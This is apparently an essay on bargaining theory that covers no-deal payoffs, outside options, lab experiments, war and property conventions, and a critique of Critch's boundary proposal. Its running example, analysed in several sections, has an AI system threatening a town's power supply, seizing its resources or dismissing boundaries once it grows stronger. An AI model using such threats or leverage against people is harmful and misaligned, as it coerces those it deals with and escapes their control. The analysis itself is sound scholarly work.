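So far, the no-deal outcome has been a single pair of payoffs. In real talks, there are at least two candidates for that pair: what the parties receive while still negotiating and what they receive after talks collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the right choice depends on why the parties want to settle.

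They started from a game that Ariel Rubinstein had analysed in 1982, in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide something. The party that receives a proposal can accept it, or refuse and make the next one. The game can go on indefinitely. In one version, the parties settle because what they are dividing loses value with each round. Suppose there are 100 points to divide and they lose a tenth of their value each round. The first party proposes to keep 52.6 and give the other 47.4. The other accepts, because refusing would let it claim 52.6 a round later, which is worth 0.9 × 52.6, or about 47.4, now. If the points lose only 1% of their value each round, the split is 50.3 to 49.7. As the loss per round approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches Nash's solution.

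That holds if both sides are equally impatient. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the formula for when they are not. With very short rounds, each party's share is the other's rate of loss divided by the sum of the two rates. If the town loses 3% of the value of a deal for each week of delay and the AI system loses 1%, the town gets 1/(3 + 1), or a quarter, and the AI system gets the rest. The effect is harsher if each party loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage. The party that proposes first then gets everything if it loses even slightly less per round than the other.

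In the other version, patience doesn't matter, but each refusal carries some chance that the talks will collapse permanently. Suppose this chance is 10% and a collapse would leave the town and the AI system with (30, 20). If the town proposes first, they agree on (66.8, 53.2), and if the AI system does, they agree on (63.2, 56.8). As the chance of collapse shrinks, both agreements approach (65, 55), which is again Nash's solution.

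Both versions lead to Nash's solution, but with different no-deal outcomes. The no-deal outcome consists of the payoffs the parties receive while they disagree if delay is the reason to settle, and the payoffs they would receive after the talks collapse if the risk of collapse is the reason. The effect of a threat can therefore depend on why the parties want to settle. Suppose the AI system leaves the power on during the talks but will certainly cut it if they collapse. If the only pressure to settle comes from delay, and the two sides are equally patient, the no-deal outcome is (30, 20) and the town gets 65. If the only pressure comes from the risk of collapse, the no-deal outcome is (0, 15) and the town gets 52.5. An AI system that cut the power during the talks and restored it after a collapse would produce the opposite pattern.

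Real negotiations usually involve both kinds of pressure, so neither pair of payoffs is exactly right. An agreement about what happens after talks collapse would give the town little protection if its lights were already off and its losses were growing every week.

### Outside options

An outside option, such as another buyer's offer, is easy to mistake for a no-deal payoff. Suppose two parties have 100 to divide, neither receives anything while they talk, and one could leave and collect 30 elsewhere. Treating the 30 as a no-deal payoff gives that party 30 plus half of the remaining 70, so the split is 65 to 35. Economists call this rule "split the difference".

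Strategic analysis gives a 50 to 50 split, as if the option did not exist. The party would get 20 less by leaving for 30, so the other side can ignore the threat to leave, just as Mohan could ignore a rival offer of £59,000. Economists call this the outside-option principle. Under this principle, the other side would have to match an option worth 60, which makes the split 60 to 40. Splitting the difference would instead give 80 to 20.

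Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, express the distinction in terms of Nash's product, which multiplies the parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. The solution maximizes this product, and an outside option is only a floor that rules out any agreement giving a party less than that option. Ray and Vohra derive this treatment from axioms for groups of any size, where several parties might leave together, and find that what a group could get by leaving always acts as a floor.

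In the plant example, another supplier's offer worth 40 to the town would not change the agreement, because the town already gets 65. Splitting the difference would wrongly move the agreement to (70, 50). An offer worth 75 would move it to (75, 45). The same reasoning applies to harmful options. If the AI system could take the town's 30 points only by abandoning the talks for good, it would end up with 50, less than the 55 it gets at (65, 55), so the town could ignore the possibility.

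The principle depends on when a party can leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that a party can walk out only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. This fits face-to-face bargaining. Avner Shaked considered quick deals over the telephone, in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. A party can then present an offer as final, and in some equilibria, but not all, the other side believes it.

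Competition between buyers raises a similar problem. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more. If the values are 100 and 30, the principle predicts a price of 50, an even split with the first buyer, because the second buyer would pay at most 30. If the second buyer's value were 60, it would predict 60. But when the parties are very patient, any price from 50 to 100 can arise in some equilibrium, and some equilibria involve inefficient delay. The principle's prediction holds if strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining, not on its history. It is therefore a reasonable guess about how patient bargainers behave, but it does not follow from rationality alone.

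Laboratory evidence supports the principle in the simplest setting. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two predictions on people who bargained with outside options. The strategic prediction, that an option matters only if a bargainer would take it, performed well against the conventional prediction that bargainers split the difference.

The effect of an outside option is harder to predict when the seller does not know how much a buyer values the good. If buyers have no outside option, the keenest buy early, so the seller learns that those who remain value the good less and has to cut the price. If buyers have one, the least keen leave first and the seller can keep the price high. In theory, then, the buyers' outside option should benefit the seller. *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) tested this in a laboratory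 and found that sellers earned less when buyers had an outside option. The theory of outside options is therefore better supported when both sides know what the deal and the alternatives are worth.

### How people respond to no-deal payoffs

In the simplest case, two people who don't mind risk divide a sum of money. Every well-known bargaining solution predicts that raising one person's no-deal payoff by £1 will raise that person's share by 50p, and that raising the other person's by £1 will lower the first person's share by 50p. The sizes of the two effects add up to a combined response of 1, a convenient measure of how strongly people respond.

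In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) measured how far agreements moved with the no-deal payoffs in two games. One was the demand game from Nash's 1953 paper, without the threats. In the other, people could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. In each round, the experimenters drew new no-deal payoffs between 5% and 45% of the total and told both people what they were. In the demand game, each of the two effects was about 0.2, so the combined response was about 40% of the prediction. In free bargaining, each effect was about 0.3, so the combined response was about 60% of the prediction.

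The weak response appeared in both early and late rounds and persisted when the experimenters moderately changed the stakes. Risk aversion cannot explain it, because in the standard models risk aversion leaves the combined response at 1 or raises it. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can account for the main results.

In that experiment, an equal split always gave both people more than no deal. Anbarci and Feltovich designed the later experiment in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017) so that this was not true for about a quarter of the pairs. They recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, who bargained in anonymous pairs over £10. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their no-deal payoff. One member of each pair had shorter strings,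 so no-deal payoffs were usually unequal and sometimes exceeded £5.

| Combined response (the theories predict 1) | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither no-deal payoff above half the total | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One no-deal payoff above half the total | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Only the last figure, 0.82, is statistically compatible with a full response. Equal splits seem to account for much of the shortfall. They made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in free bargaining when neither person had a no-deal payoff above £5, but 5% and 8% when one person did. An equal split is a focal point until it would leave someone worse off than no deal, and people then look for another rule.

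Other experiments point the same way. In a study by Fischer, Güth and Pull that the 2017 paper summarizes, people stated both an ambitious demand and a fallback demand under eleven different no-deal outcomes. Their demands showed combined responses of 0.71 and 0.78. In 1982, Hoffman and Spitzer found that many pairs split the money equally even when one person could have had about 80% of it with no deal. Those pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, so the embarrassment of taking more may have mattered.

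When people divide money and neither has a cap, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions predict the same agreement, and the experiments contradict both. The experiments therefore don't favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, even though its agreement also moved less than Nash's after the power cut. If the town and the AI system bargained like the Aberdeen students, the power cut would move the agreement by about 8 points in free bargaining or about 3 points in the demand game, compared with 12.5 under Nash's solution. But students dividing £10 are weak evidence about a town facing a blackout, and an AI system may not find equal splits attractive.

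The failure rates may be more informative. Every pair in the 2017 experiment had something to gain from a deal, and both people knew all the payoffs. Even so, 38% of the pairs in the demand game and 20% of those in free bargaining failed to agree. If one in five negotiations between the town and the AI system failed and the rest ended at Nash's solution, the town would average 58 points and the AI system 48 without the threat of a power cut. With the threat, the averages would be 42 and 57. The AI system would gain 9 points and the town would lose 16, because the power would actually be cut in a fifth of the negotiations.

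## 1994 to 2002: no-deal outcomes when force is possible

The plant example could list a power cut as one more pair of payoffs because both sides know what it would do. The result of a fight is harder to write down because either side might win. Political scientists who study war often treat the expected result of a fight as the no-deal outcome between two states. On that view, a border affects the no-deal outcome only to the extent that the state behind it could defend it. Several economists, however, noticed that people will accept losses far greater than the value of what they regard as theirs in order to defend it, and that others know this.

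### A fight as the no-deal outcome

War always causes losses, so whatever division it produces, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided those losses. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this observation to derive a range of possible settlements.

Let the whole stake be worth 1. Side 1 would win all of it with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c1 and c2. The no-deal outcome is then (p − c1, 1 − p − c2). Side 2 will not accept less than its own part of that pair, and side 1 will not accept less than p − c1, which leaves at most 1 − p + c1 for side 2. In any settlement that both prefer to fighting, side 2's share therefore lies between

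(1 − p) − c2 and (1 − p) + c1.

The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people divide $100, and either can pay $20 to start a fight that each has an even chance of winning. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split from ($31, $69) to ($69, $31). If the prize were instead worth 1, side 1 had a 70% chance of winning, and fighting cost side 1 0.1 and side 2 0.15, side 2's share could be anything from 0.15 to 0.4.

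Nash's solution would pick the middle of the range, so side 1 would get p + (c2 − c1)/2, or 0.725 in the second example. Side 1 does better if it is more likely to win or if fighting hurts it less than it hurts side 2. The formula does not depend on who originally held the land.

Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory which both sides know exists, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the stake can be split finely. The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the sides can use money or a lottery to divide almost anything. Mafia dons, for instance, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell (2006) later argued that supposedly indivisible stakes are a case of the sides being unable to commit to a deal, rather than a separate cause of war.

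Fearon found two explanations of war convincing. The first is that each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value a fight at $80 and no split could satisfy them. Rational sides could correct such a mistake by sharing what they know, but neither can simply believe the other. The second is that a rising power might gladly promise a declining one not to use its future strength, but nothing binds it to the promise, so the declining power may prefer to fight while it still can.

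In some theories, the expected fight has even more influence on the agreement. In *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. A legal battle would waste seven, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Nash's solution splits the seven equally, which gives 5.5 and 4.5. In Esteban and Sákovics's theory, the siblings first concede each other the two euros and the one, then concede what each would get from a battle over the remaining seven, and so on. The concessions add up to 6.67 and 3.33, which preserves the battle's two-to-one ratio, whereas Nash's equal split of the gains reduces it.

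### When an existing division survives

Most disputes over territory start from a division already in place. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, added force to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers to study when such a division lasts. Each side keeps its current share of the benefits while the talks go on. A side that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or try to impose a settlement by force, which wins that side everything with a probability both sides know. Each side knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's.

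Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than it would get in the same talks without the option of force. Since both sides lose something by fighting, at most one of two patient sides can be dissatisfied. If one is, the talks consist of a single offer, which the dissatisfied side accepts or answers with force. It doesn't make a counteroffer because the satisfied side will never offer more than fighting is worth to the toughest opponent it might still be facing, and that opponent would rather fight now than haggle for the same amount later. Once the toughest opponents are ruled out, the same reasoning applies to the next toughest.

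Suppose two patient, risk-neutral states each hold 50 of 100 points of territory, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning everything in a war. War would cost the weaker state 10 points. It knows only that the stronger state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25. Offering the stronger state 75 points would guarantee peace, because even at the lowest possible cost it expects only 75 from fighting. But the weaker state does best on average by offering 72.5 and accepting a one-in-eight risk of war. If the stronger state's chance of victory were 55% or less, it could not expect more from fighting than the 50 points it already holds, and the division would stand.

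In Powell's model, war is least likely when the division that two states expect from fighting is close to the division they already have. A small state can be safe beside a large one if its share of the territory is about equal to its chance of winning. This result supports neither side of a long debate among scholars of international relations over whether war is least likely when two states are equally strong or when one is much stronger. The statistical studies that Powell cites on that question contradict each other. In the model, as the gap between the expected and existing divisions grows, the risk of war rises or stays level if both sides are neutral towards risk, though it may fall if they differ enough in what they stand to gain and lose.

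This is a problem for a default that relies on boundaries alone. In Powell's model, respect for the town's boundary would be stable only while the boundary roughly matched what the town could defend. If the AI system grew stronger and the boundary stayed where it was, the boundary would become a source of conflict.

### Lines that people defend at a loss

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, contains an experiment in which people played two commanders on a map with a river. Each commander wanted to hold as much ground as possible and avoid a clash. Each had to choose a line for the troops without communicating with the other. Most people in both roles drew the line exactly along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

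Schelling argued that such focal points matter even when the two sides can talk. Troops who fall back to a river can make a stand there, and their opponents will expect them to. If they fall back a little further, there is no obvious next place to stop. In the same way, a negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, while one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Schelling saw old borders, natural boundaries and the 38th parallel in Korea as focal points of the same kind. The place where people settle need not be fair, and the geography may favour one side.

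David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) uses this idea, rather than law or morality, to explain why people respect property. Friedman, an economist, would do nothing about a neighbour who grows ugly flowers but would retaliate against one who dumps garbage on his lawn. He would also refuse to pay a neighbour who demanded a modest tribute for not playing a trumpet fanfare at 3 a.m. every day, even if legal remedies cost more.

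Friedman's *A Positive Account of Rights* gives a later version of the argument. The neighbour threatens to tip his trash over the fence, which would cost the homeowner $10 to $20 a week to deal with, unless the homeowner pays him $5 a week. Friedman predicts that the homeowner will refuse and, if necessary, spend far more than $20 a week getting the authorities to act, because paying would invite further demands. The refusal is also more credible than the threat, because zero is the only payment that both people can see as a natural stopping place. Nothing distinguishes $5 from $6, so the neighbour can't convincingly insist on $5.

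Friedman reads the Falklands War of 1982 in the same way. Britain could have moved all the islanders to England and supported them for life for much less than it spent on recapturing the islands. But other states could recognize a policy of defending all British boundaries, and could not recognize one that made an exception for the Falklands.

Territorial birds and fish behave similarly, fighting an intruder harder the further it comes in, so the pattern is older than any legal system, as Friedman points out in *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010). The essay also gives a reason why some rights work better than others. People can all defend their own bodies and belongings without their claims conflicting, while claims on what other people must provide conflict constantly. A rule that each party keeps what is inside its own boundary is therefore workable if the parties agree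 on where the boundaries are.

Friedman expects violent conflict to be especially likely between cultures that see the world differently, because each side may regard a different line as the natural one. In the 1994 essay, he also assumes that the two farmers in his central example, who settle on the stream between their farms as the boundary, are about equally able to hurt each other. A town and an AI system might see different lines as natural, and might not be so evenly matched.

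*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) uses a small game to show what the convention contributes. Two people can each claim or leave an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that person gets 99 and the other gets nothing. If both do, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. In both, the person expected to defer would lose 1 by claiming. With no shared idea of who owns the asset, the remaining equilibrium is for each to claim it with a probability of 99%, and each gets zero on average. A shared expectation about who owns the asset therefore raises their combined payoff from 0 to 99 without any need for police.

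However, nobody wins the fight that Myerson describes. If a challenger had an even chance of getting the asset, claiming it would be worth 49.5 minus the cost of the fight, so the convention would hold only if that cost were above 49.5. Friedman's stubborn homeowners impose such a cost because they are known to resist out of all proportion to what is at stake. In Fearon's model, higher costs of fighting widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to a fight, so an existing boundary is more likely to fall within it. Power therefore limits which boundaries can last, and a focal point can settle which of those the parties use. But a convention gives little help to an owner who can't make a fight costly, because the other side has no reason to follow it.

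### Guns, labour and three ways to divide land

It takes resources to be able to defend a boundary or to cross one. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, asked which bargaining solution wastes the least on both. In their model, preparing a threat uses up part of the total available to share, whereas in Nash's threat game each side could choose a threat without reducing that total.

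Two sides each have human capital, which they can turn into "guns" or labour. Labour and land together produce a consumption good, and each extra unit of land adds less output than the last. Each side may own some land securely, and another piece is in dispute. Both sides first choose how many guns to make, and no contract can limit the number. Then they divide the disputed land, knowing that if they don't agree they will fight for all of it. Each side's chance of winning depends on how many guns each side has. Guns can also stand for lawyers' fees or lobbying.

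A side's no-deal payoff is its expected output from the fight. Its ideal payoff is its output if the other side gets only as much land as would make it indifferent to fighting. Because extra land adds less and less, a certain half of the land is worth more than an even chance of all of it, so there is always a range of divisions that both prefer to a fight. Anbarci and colleagues compared three rules for choosing within that range:

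- The split-the-surplus rule gives both sides the same gain over their no-deal payoffs.
- The equal-sacrifice solution leaves both sides the same distance below their ideal payoffs.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their greatest possible gain.

If the two sides are identical, each ends up with as many guns as the other and half of the disputed land under all three rules. The guns give neither side an advantage and only take labour away from production. The rules differ in how much incentive they give each side to arm. Anbarci and colleagues proved that splitting the surplus leads to the most guns, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to fewer, and equal sacrifice to the fewest, so both sides are best off under equal sacrifice.

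The sizes depend on the details, but a simple case shows that they can be large. Suppose each side has 100 units of human capital and no secure land, 100 units of land are in dispute, output is the square root of land times labour, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the guns. Solving the model gives these figures for each side:

| Division rule | Guns | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
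| Split the surplus | 45 | 55 | 52 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 | 65 | 57 |
| Equal sacrifice | 27 | 73 | 60 |
| No guns, for comparison | 0 | 100 | 71 |

Under the split-the-surplus rule, an extra gun raises its owner's no-deal payoff and lowers the other side's, and both changes increase the owner's share. The gun also reduces output, but that loss comes out of the surplus, so the two sides share it. Under equal sacrifice, an extra gun helps its owner only by lowering the other side's ideal payoff. It also lowers the owner's own ideal payoff, which reduces the owner's share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses both the no-deal and the ideal payoffs, and its incentive to arm is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

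The result depends on each additional piece of land being worth less than the last. If the sides could trade payoffs one for one without caps, as the hot-dog vendors could, all three rules would pick the same agreement and discourage guns equally.

Anbarci and colleagues could not prove a general ranking for sides that are unlike, so they ran numerical examples. Equal sacrifice was still best for both sides if they were similar enough or the disputed land mattered enough. When the differences were large, sometimes no rule was best for both, because each rule also gave the two sides different shares. Neither of the other rules was ever best for both. They left Nash's solution out of the proof because it is hard to compare with the others, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

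They concluded that a norm against threats can be useful even among people who keep arming, if it makes agreements less sensitive to what would happen in a fight. This gives a selfish reason, independent of rights, for something close to the boundary-based default. But the argument is strongest for two equals, and a town beside a much more capable AI system may be the case in which no rule suits both. The model also takes the division rule as given. A side with more guns might do better by insisting on another rule, and the proof gives no reason why it wouldn't.

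### Equal sacrifice in the plant example

With a no-deal outcome of (30, 20), the ideal point in the plant example is (100, 80). Equal sacrifice means 100 − x = 80 − y. Since x + y = 120 on the frontier, the agreement is (70, 50), which leaves each side 30 points short of its ideal.

A power cut lowers the no-deal outcome to (0, 15) but doesn't move the ideal point. The agreement therefore stays at (70, 50), and the threat gains nothing, compared with 12.5 points under Nash's solution. Shutting off the cooling water gains the town nothing either, so neither side has a reason to prepare its threat.

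An AI system would still gain from theft, because the ability to seize the town's 30 points would lower the town's ideal payoff to 70. The condition becomes 70 − x = 80 − y, which gives (55, 65). The town loses 15 points, compared with 18.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 25 under Nash's.

As with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the protection against blackouts depends on the caps. If the town's no-deal payoff were 60, the AI system's ideal payoff would be 60, and a power cut would raise that ideal. Equal sacrifice also treats a point on the town's scale as comparable with a point on the AI system's, a weakness that Nash avoided. Doubling all the town's scores would move the agreement from (70, 50) to the deal that scored (80, 40) before the doubling. Anbarci and colleagues could ignore this problem because both sides in their model produce the same good.

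### The legal version

International law has a rule against profiting from some threats. Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. A state can therefore refuse to sign and keep its territory, at least in law.

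The two articles cover less than the boundary-based default would. States may still use force in self-defence, so a peace treaty that an aggressor signs after losing can be valid. Most lawyers take "force" to mean armed force, which leaves out most economic pressure. The 1969 conference condemned political and economic coercion only in a separate, non-binding declaration.

Enforcement is the larger gap. A government can punish people who use organized violence at home, but Fearon notes that no agency can credibly threaten reprisals against states that use force to settle disputes. One exception came after Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, when the United Nations Security Council declared the annexation void and authorized the military campaign that reversed it. Any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed that campaign.

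Declaring an agreement void removes part of the reward for a threat. Nash's 1953 theory needed an umpire to enforce both threats and bargains, and under Article 52 the umpire would not enforce bargains that unlawful force produced. This matters most when the victim would have to keep complying for years, as with a tribute or a lease, and less when something has already been handed over, because someone then has to recover it.

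Suppose a similar rule protected the town, and the AI system had cut the power to get the agreement at (52.5, 67.5). A court that voided the contract would leave the two without a deal. If the power were still off, the outcome would be (0, 15), and the town would be 52.5 points worse off than under the contract. The town would also need the court to order the power back on, and somebody able to carry out the order.

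## 2022: Critch's argument that boundaries fix the no-deal outcome

Critch's proposal relies on protection that already exists when the talks begin, whereas a court that voids a forced agreement acts only after somebody has used force. The bargaining argument takes up only about a page of the 2022 post.

### The argument step by step

1. Payoffs alone leave too many outcomes open. Results known as folk theorems show that when players can make commitments to each other, or meet repeatedly, a huge range of outcomes can be stable. If the town and the AI system traded every month, a deal worth (50, 60) could last because whoever broke it would lose the future trade, and so could one worth (90, 25).
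2. Bargaining theory picks one point from this range, but Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both need a constant no-deal outcome.
3. The no-deal outcome is not constant in practice, because what a party does during the talks can change what happens to it afterwards. Nash recognized this in 1953. In Critch's example, somebody who makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation may end up under arrest, while an ordinary failure would have sent both people home.
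4. A no-deal payoff therefore means little unless something protects it from the talks. For many people, home is the protected place.
5. Boundaries provide that protection, so anyone looking for the no-deal outcome should ask which protections existed before the talks.

Critch presents the first four steps as an uncontroversial overview of established research and labels the fifth "research ideas".

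The fourth step is less settled than that. Nash's 1953 theory handles a no-deal outcome that the two sides can change, without any protection, and it gives a definite though unpleasant answer in the plant example, (−2, 3). Since bargaining theory has an answer without boundaries, the case for them has to be that Nash's answer is a bad one, because it rewards the ability to do harm and assumes that both sides can bind themselves to their threats.

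Critch also mentions the Kalais' coco value, which doesn't need a constant no-deal outcome, but he objects that it assumes transferable utility, which runs into the problem of comparing one party's utility with another's. In the comments, the AI researcher John Wentworth replied that the method needs only something like money, in amounts small enough that each extra unit is worth about the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that the most important games, such as superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the resources of the universe, are too big for this. Wentworth suspected that a weaker assumption would be enough.

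### Walls, conventions and a veil of ignorance

Critch would look for protection in three places, moving to the next only if the last one fails:

- a physically identifiable boundary that is strong enough to let each party disengage and use its resources inside it
- an existing social convention that protects the boundary
- an agreement to respect each other's boundaries that the parties would have made behind a veil of ignorance

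Whether a wall protects a party depends on what the other party can do. The locks on the plant's control room may stop everyone in the town, while the town's power lines hang on poles in the open. The walls alone would then give a no-deal outcome of (0, 15), because nothing physical stops the AI system from cutting the power. Critch does not discuss walls that protect only one party. Presumably the town would have to rely on a convention. A wall that works when the talks begin can also be useless a year later if the other party is an AI system whose abilities are growing.

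Conventions can protect people who have no walls. Critch mentions norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people", which simplify bargaining by giving everyone a known fallback. But the arrest example shows that a convention works by lowering the payoff of whoever breaks it, not by making the no-deal outcome constant. This discourages threats in the same way as the 25-point penalty that restored the agreement to (65, 55).

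A convention can also treat the threat itself as a boundary crossing. Critch describes a culture in which a man who has violent thoughts about his friends should keep those thoughts to himself so that his friends don't feel threatened. Under such a norm, the AI system would already be in the wrong when it announced the power cut. In Nash's theory, a threat works without being carried out, so a rule against announcing threats would act earlier than a rule against carrying them out. Somebody would still have to punish the announcement, and the AI system could get around the rule by letting the town notice the switch.

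The philosopher John Rawls popularized the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy, so they can't tailor the rules to themselves. Critch suggests that parties who would have chosen to respect boundaries behind such a veil may already have agreed to do so "acausally", meaning that each reasons its way to the same agreement without communicating.

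The plant example supports this less strongly than one might expect. Suppose a party must choose between two rules before knowing whether it will be the town or the AI system, with even chances of each. The boundary-based default leads to an agreement of (65, 55). A rule that lets the AI system threaten to cut the power leads to (52.5, 67.5). The party's expected payoff is 60 under both rules, because a threat that nobody carries out only moves points from one side to the other. A party that is indifferent to risk would have no reason to prefer the boundary rule.

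The boundary rule does better when talks sometimes fail. If one negotiation in five breaks down, it averages 53 points, compared with 49.5 for the threat. A party that dislikes risk would also choose the boundary rule, because the two positions are closer together under it. However, these averages add the town's points to the AI system's, and utility scales alone don't justify adding points across parties.

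A hypothetical agreement also binds nobody. An AI system that already controls the switch could accept that it would have chosen the boundary rule behind the veil and still use the switch.

### People who cannot accept any fallback

A commenter under Critch's post argued that the veil would fail even among humans. The commenter imagined billions of people negotiating over what an AI system should do. One of them, Steve, believes that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell and counts most people as heretics. Another, Bob, does not want a clever AI system to hurt him as much as it can. Steve would regard any fallback that spares Bob as a moral abomination, and Bob would reject any fallback that doesn't spare him. Hiding Steve's religion from him behind the veil doesn't help, because the person who then agrees is no longer Steve in any sense he would recognize. Giving in to people like Steve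 wouldn't be enough either, because two of them may each consider the other a heretic.

The objection is strong against unanimous consent, but a no-deal outcome doesn't generally need consent, because it is what happens when the parties fail to agree. If a strong wall or a working convention protects Bob, the fallback applies even if Steve hates it. The objection therefore counts mainly against the veil, the only one of Critch's three protections that depends on what everyone would accept.

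It matters more when somebody is designing the fallback, as the builders of a very powerful AI system might have to. They could not defend their choice by claiming that everybody would have agreed to it. The commenter's own solution was to stop trying to satisfy Steve and to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI system adopts preferences about that person. This comes close to a boundary rule, but the argument for it depends on what would happen to the victims without it.

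### Going home as an outside option

Critch describes the fallback as a safe place to walk away to, which gives each party a "walk away price". By the outside-option principle, such a fallback only sets the minimum each party will accept. But Critch's argument requires the fallback to be the point from which the parties measure their gains.

Suppose that while the town and the AI system negotiate, an interim contract has the town buying emergency power at a high price. The contract is worth 10 to the town and 40 to the AI system. Either side can end it and go home, but that also ends the talks and fixes the payoffs at (30, 20) permanently. If delay is the only reason to settle and the two sides are equally patient, they agree on (45, 75). The town's home is safe throughout, yet the town gets 20 points less than it would at (65, 55). It can't improve its terms by threatening to leave, because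 leaving would give it 30 instead of 45.

In this example, the floors don't even narrow the range of efficient deals. Along the frontier, the town's payoff runs from 40 to 100 and the AI system's from 20 to 80, so every point satisfies their floors of 30 and 20. If boundaries gave the parties only these floors, the result could be anywhere from (40, 80) to (100, 20).

The town would do better if it could go home and continue the talks from there. It would end the interim contract on the first day, so the payoffs during the talks would be (30, 20) and the agreement would return to (65, 55). Boundaries can therefore determine the division when the parties bargain from inside them, or when the main pressure to settle is the risk that talks will collapse and send both sides home. They guarantee each party only a minimum payoff when a party can go home only by ending the talks and some other arrangement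 sets the payoffs in the meantime.

Homes can also become worse without anybody crossing a boundary. Another commenter asked Critch whether there is a boundary between a cell and its mitochondria, the structures that supply most of its energy. The commenter suggested that the boundary dissolves as cooperation becomes perfect and the alternative to cooperating becomes infinitely bad. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, but they can no longer survive outside the cell.

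A less extreme version of this could happen to the town. If it scrapped its generators because the plant's electricity was cheaper, its no-deal payoff might fall from 30 to 5. The next negotiation would then lead to (52.5, 67.5), the same agreement as if the AI system had threatened a blackout. The town would have agreed to every step, and it might have gained from the cheap electricity in the meantime.

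### Harm from inside one's own boundary

A party that stays within its own boundary can still refuse to trade or otherwise hurt its neighbour. Suppose the plant's cooling water comes from a reservoir inside the town's boundary, so the town can close the valve without touching anything that belongs to the AI system. As before, the AI system then loses 12 points and the town loses 2. Suppose also that the AI system could buy up the fuel that the town's generators burn, in which case the town would lose 16 points and the AI system 4. Neither act crosses a boundary, but both change the agreement under Nash's solution.

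| If talks fail | No-deal outcome | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side tries to hurt the other | (30, 20) | (65, 55) |
| The AI system buys up the fuel | (14, 16) | (59, 61) |
| The town closes the valve | (28, 8) | (70, 50) |
| Both | (12, 4) | (64, 56) |

All four no-deal outcomes respect every boundary, but the town's share ranges from 59 to 70. A ban on crossing boundaries narrows the range of threats but still leaves more than one possible no-deal outcome.

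Critch's phrase "do your own thing" might rule out some of these acts, if it means that each party does what it would have done had there been nothing to negotiate. The AI system could then buy only as much fuel as it wanted for itself. But applying this reading would require knowing the AI system's motives, which boundaries don't determine. The reservoir is an even harder case because, if the town has always supplied the water, going home could mean that the supply continues or that it stops. The agreement differs by 5 points between these two readings, even if nobody threatens anything.

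### Arbitrary and unjust boundaries

One commenter asked how Critch would recognize a boundary that deserves no respect. Examples included almost all software patents and national borders that don't match where people with different political preferences live. Someone replied in agreement, adding that many people say they are "setting a boundary" to manipulate others into respecting one that isn't real.

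Critch's definition deals with the manipulators, since a boundary must be more than the private judgement of whoever is inside it. But it leaves the problem of borders unresolved, because a national border is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, regardless of how it came to be where it is.

The same commenter asked whether a new political system would have any reason to recognize the borders of the United States if it were hundreds of times richer than the old one and more democratically legitimate. The commenter suggested that it might never have had a reason to ask for the old powers' consent. An AI system that had become much more capable than the people around it could make the same argument about the town. Critch's three protections would then give the town little defense, because its walls would no longer be strong, the AI system could dismiss the conventions as relics of an older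 balance of power, and the veil binds nobody.

The location of a boundary can greatly affect the agreement. Suppose the town long ago took a river from the plant's owners, and the river is worth 10 points to whichever side has it. With the river inside the town's boundary, the no-deal outcome is (30, 20) and the agreement is (65, 55). If the river went back to the plant, the no-deal outcome would be (20, 30) and the agreement would be (55, 65). The town still gains 10 points from the old theft in every new negotiation, and a rule that starts from existing boundaries protects that gain.

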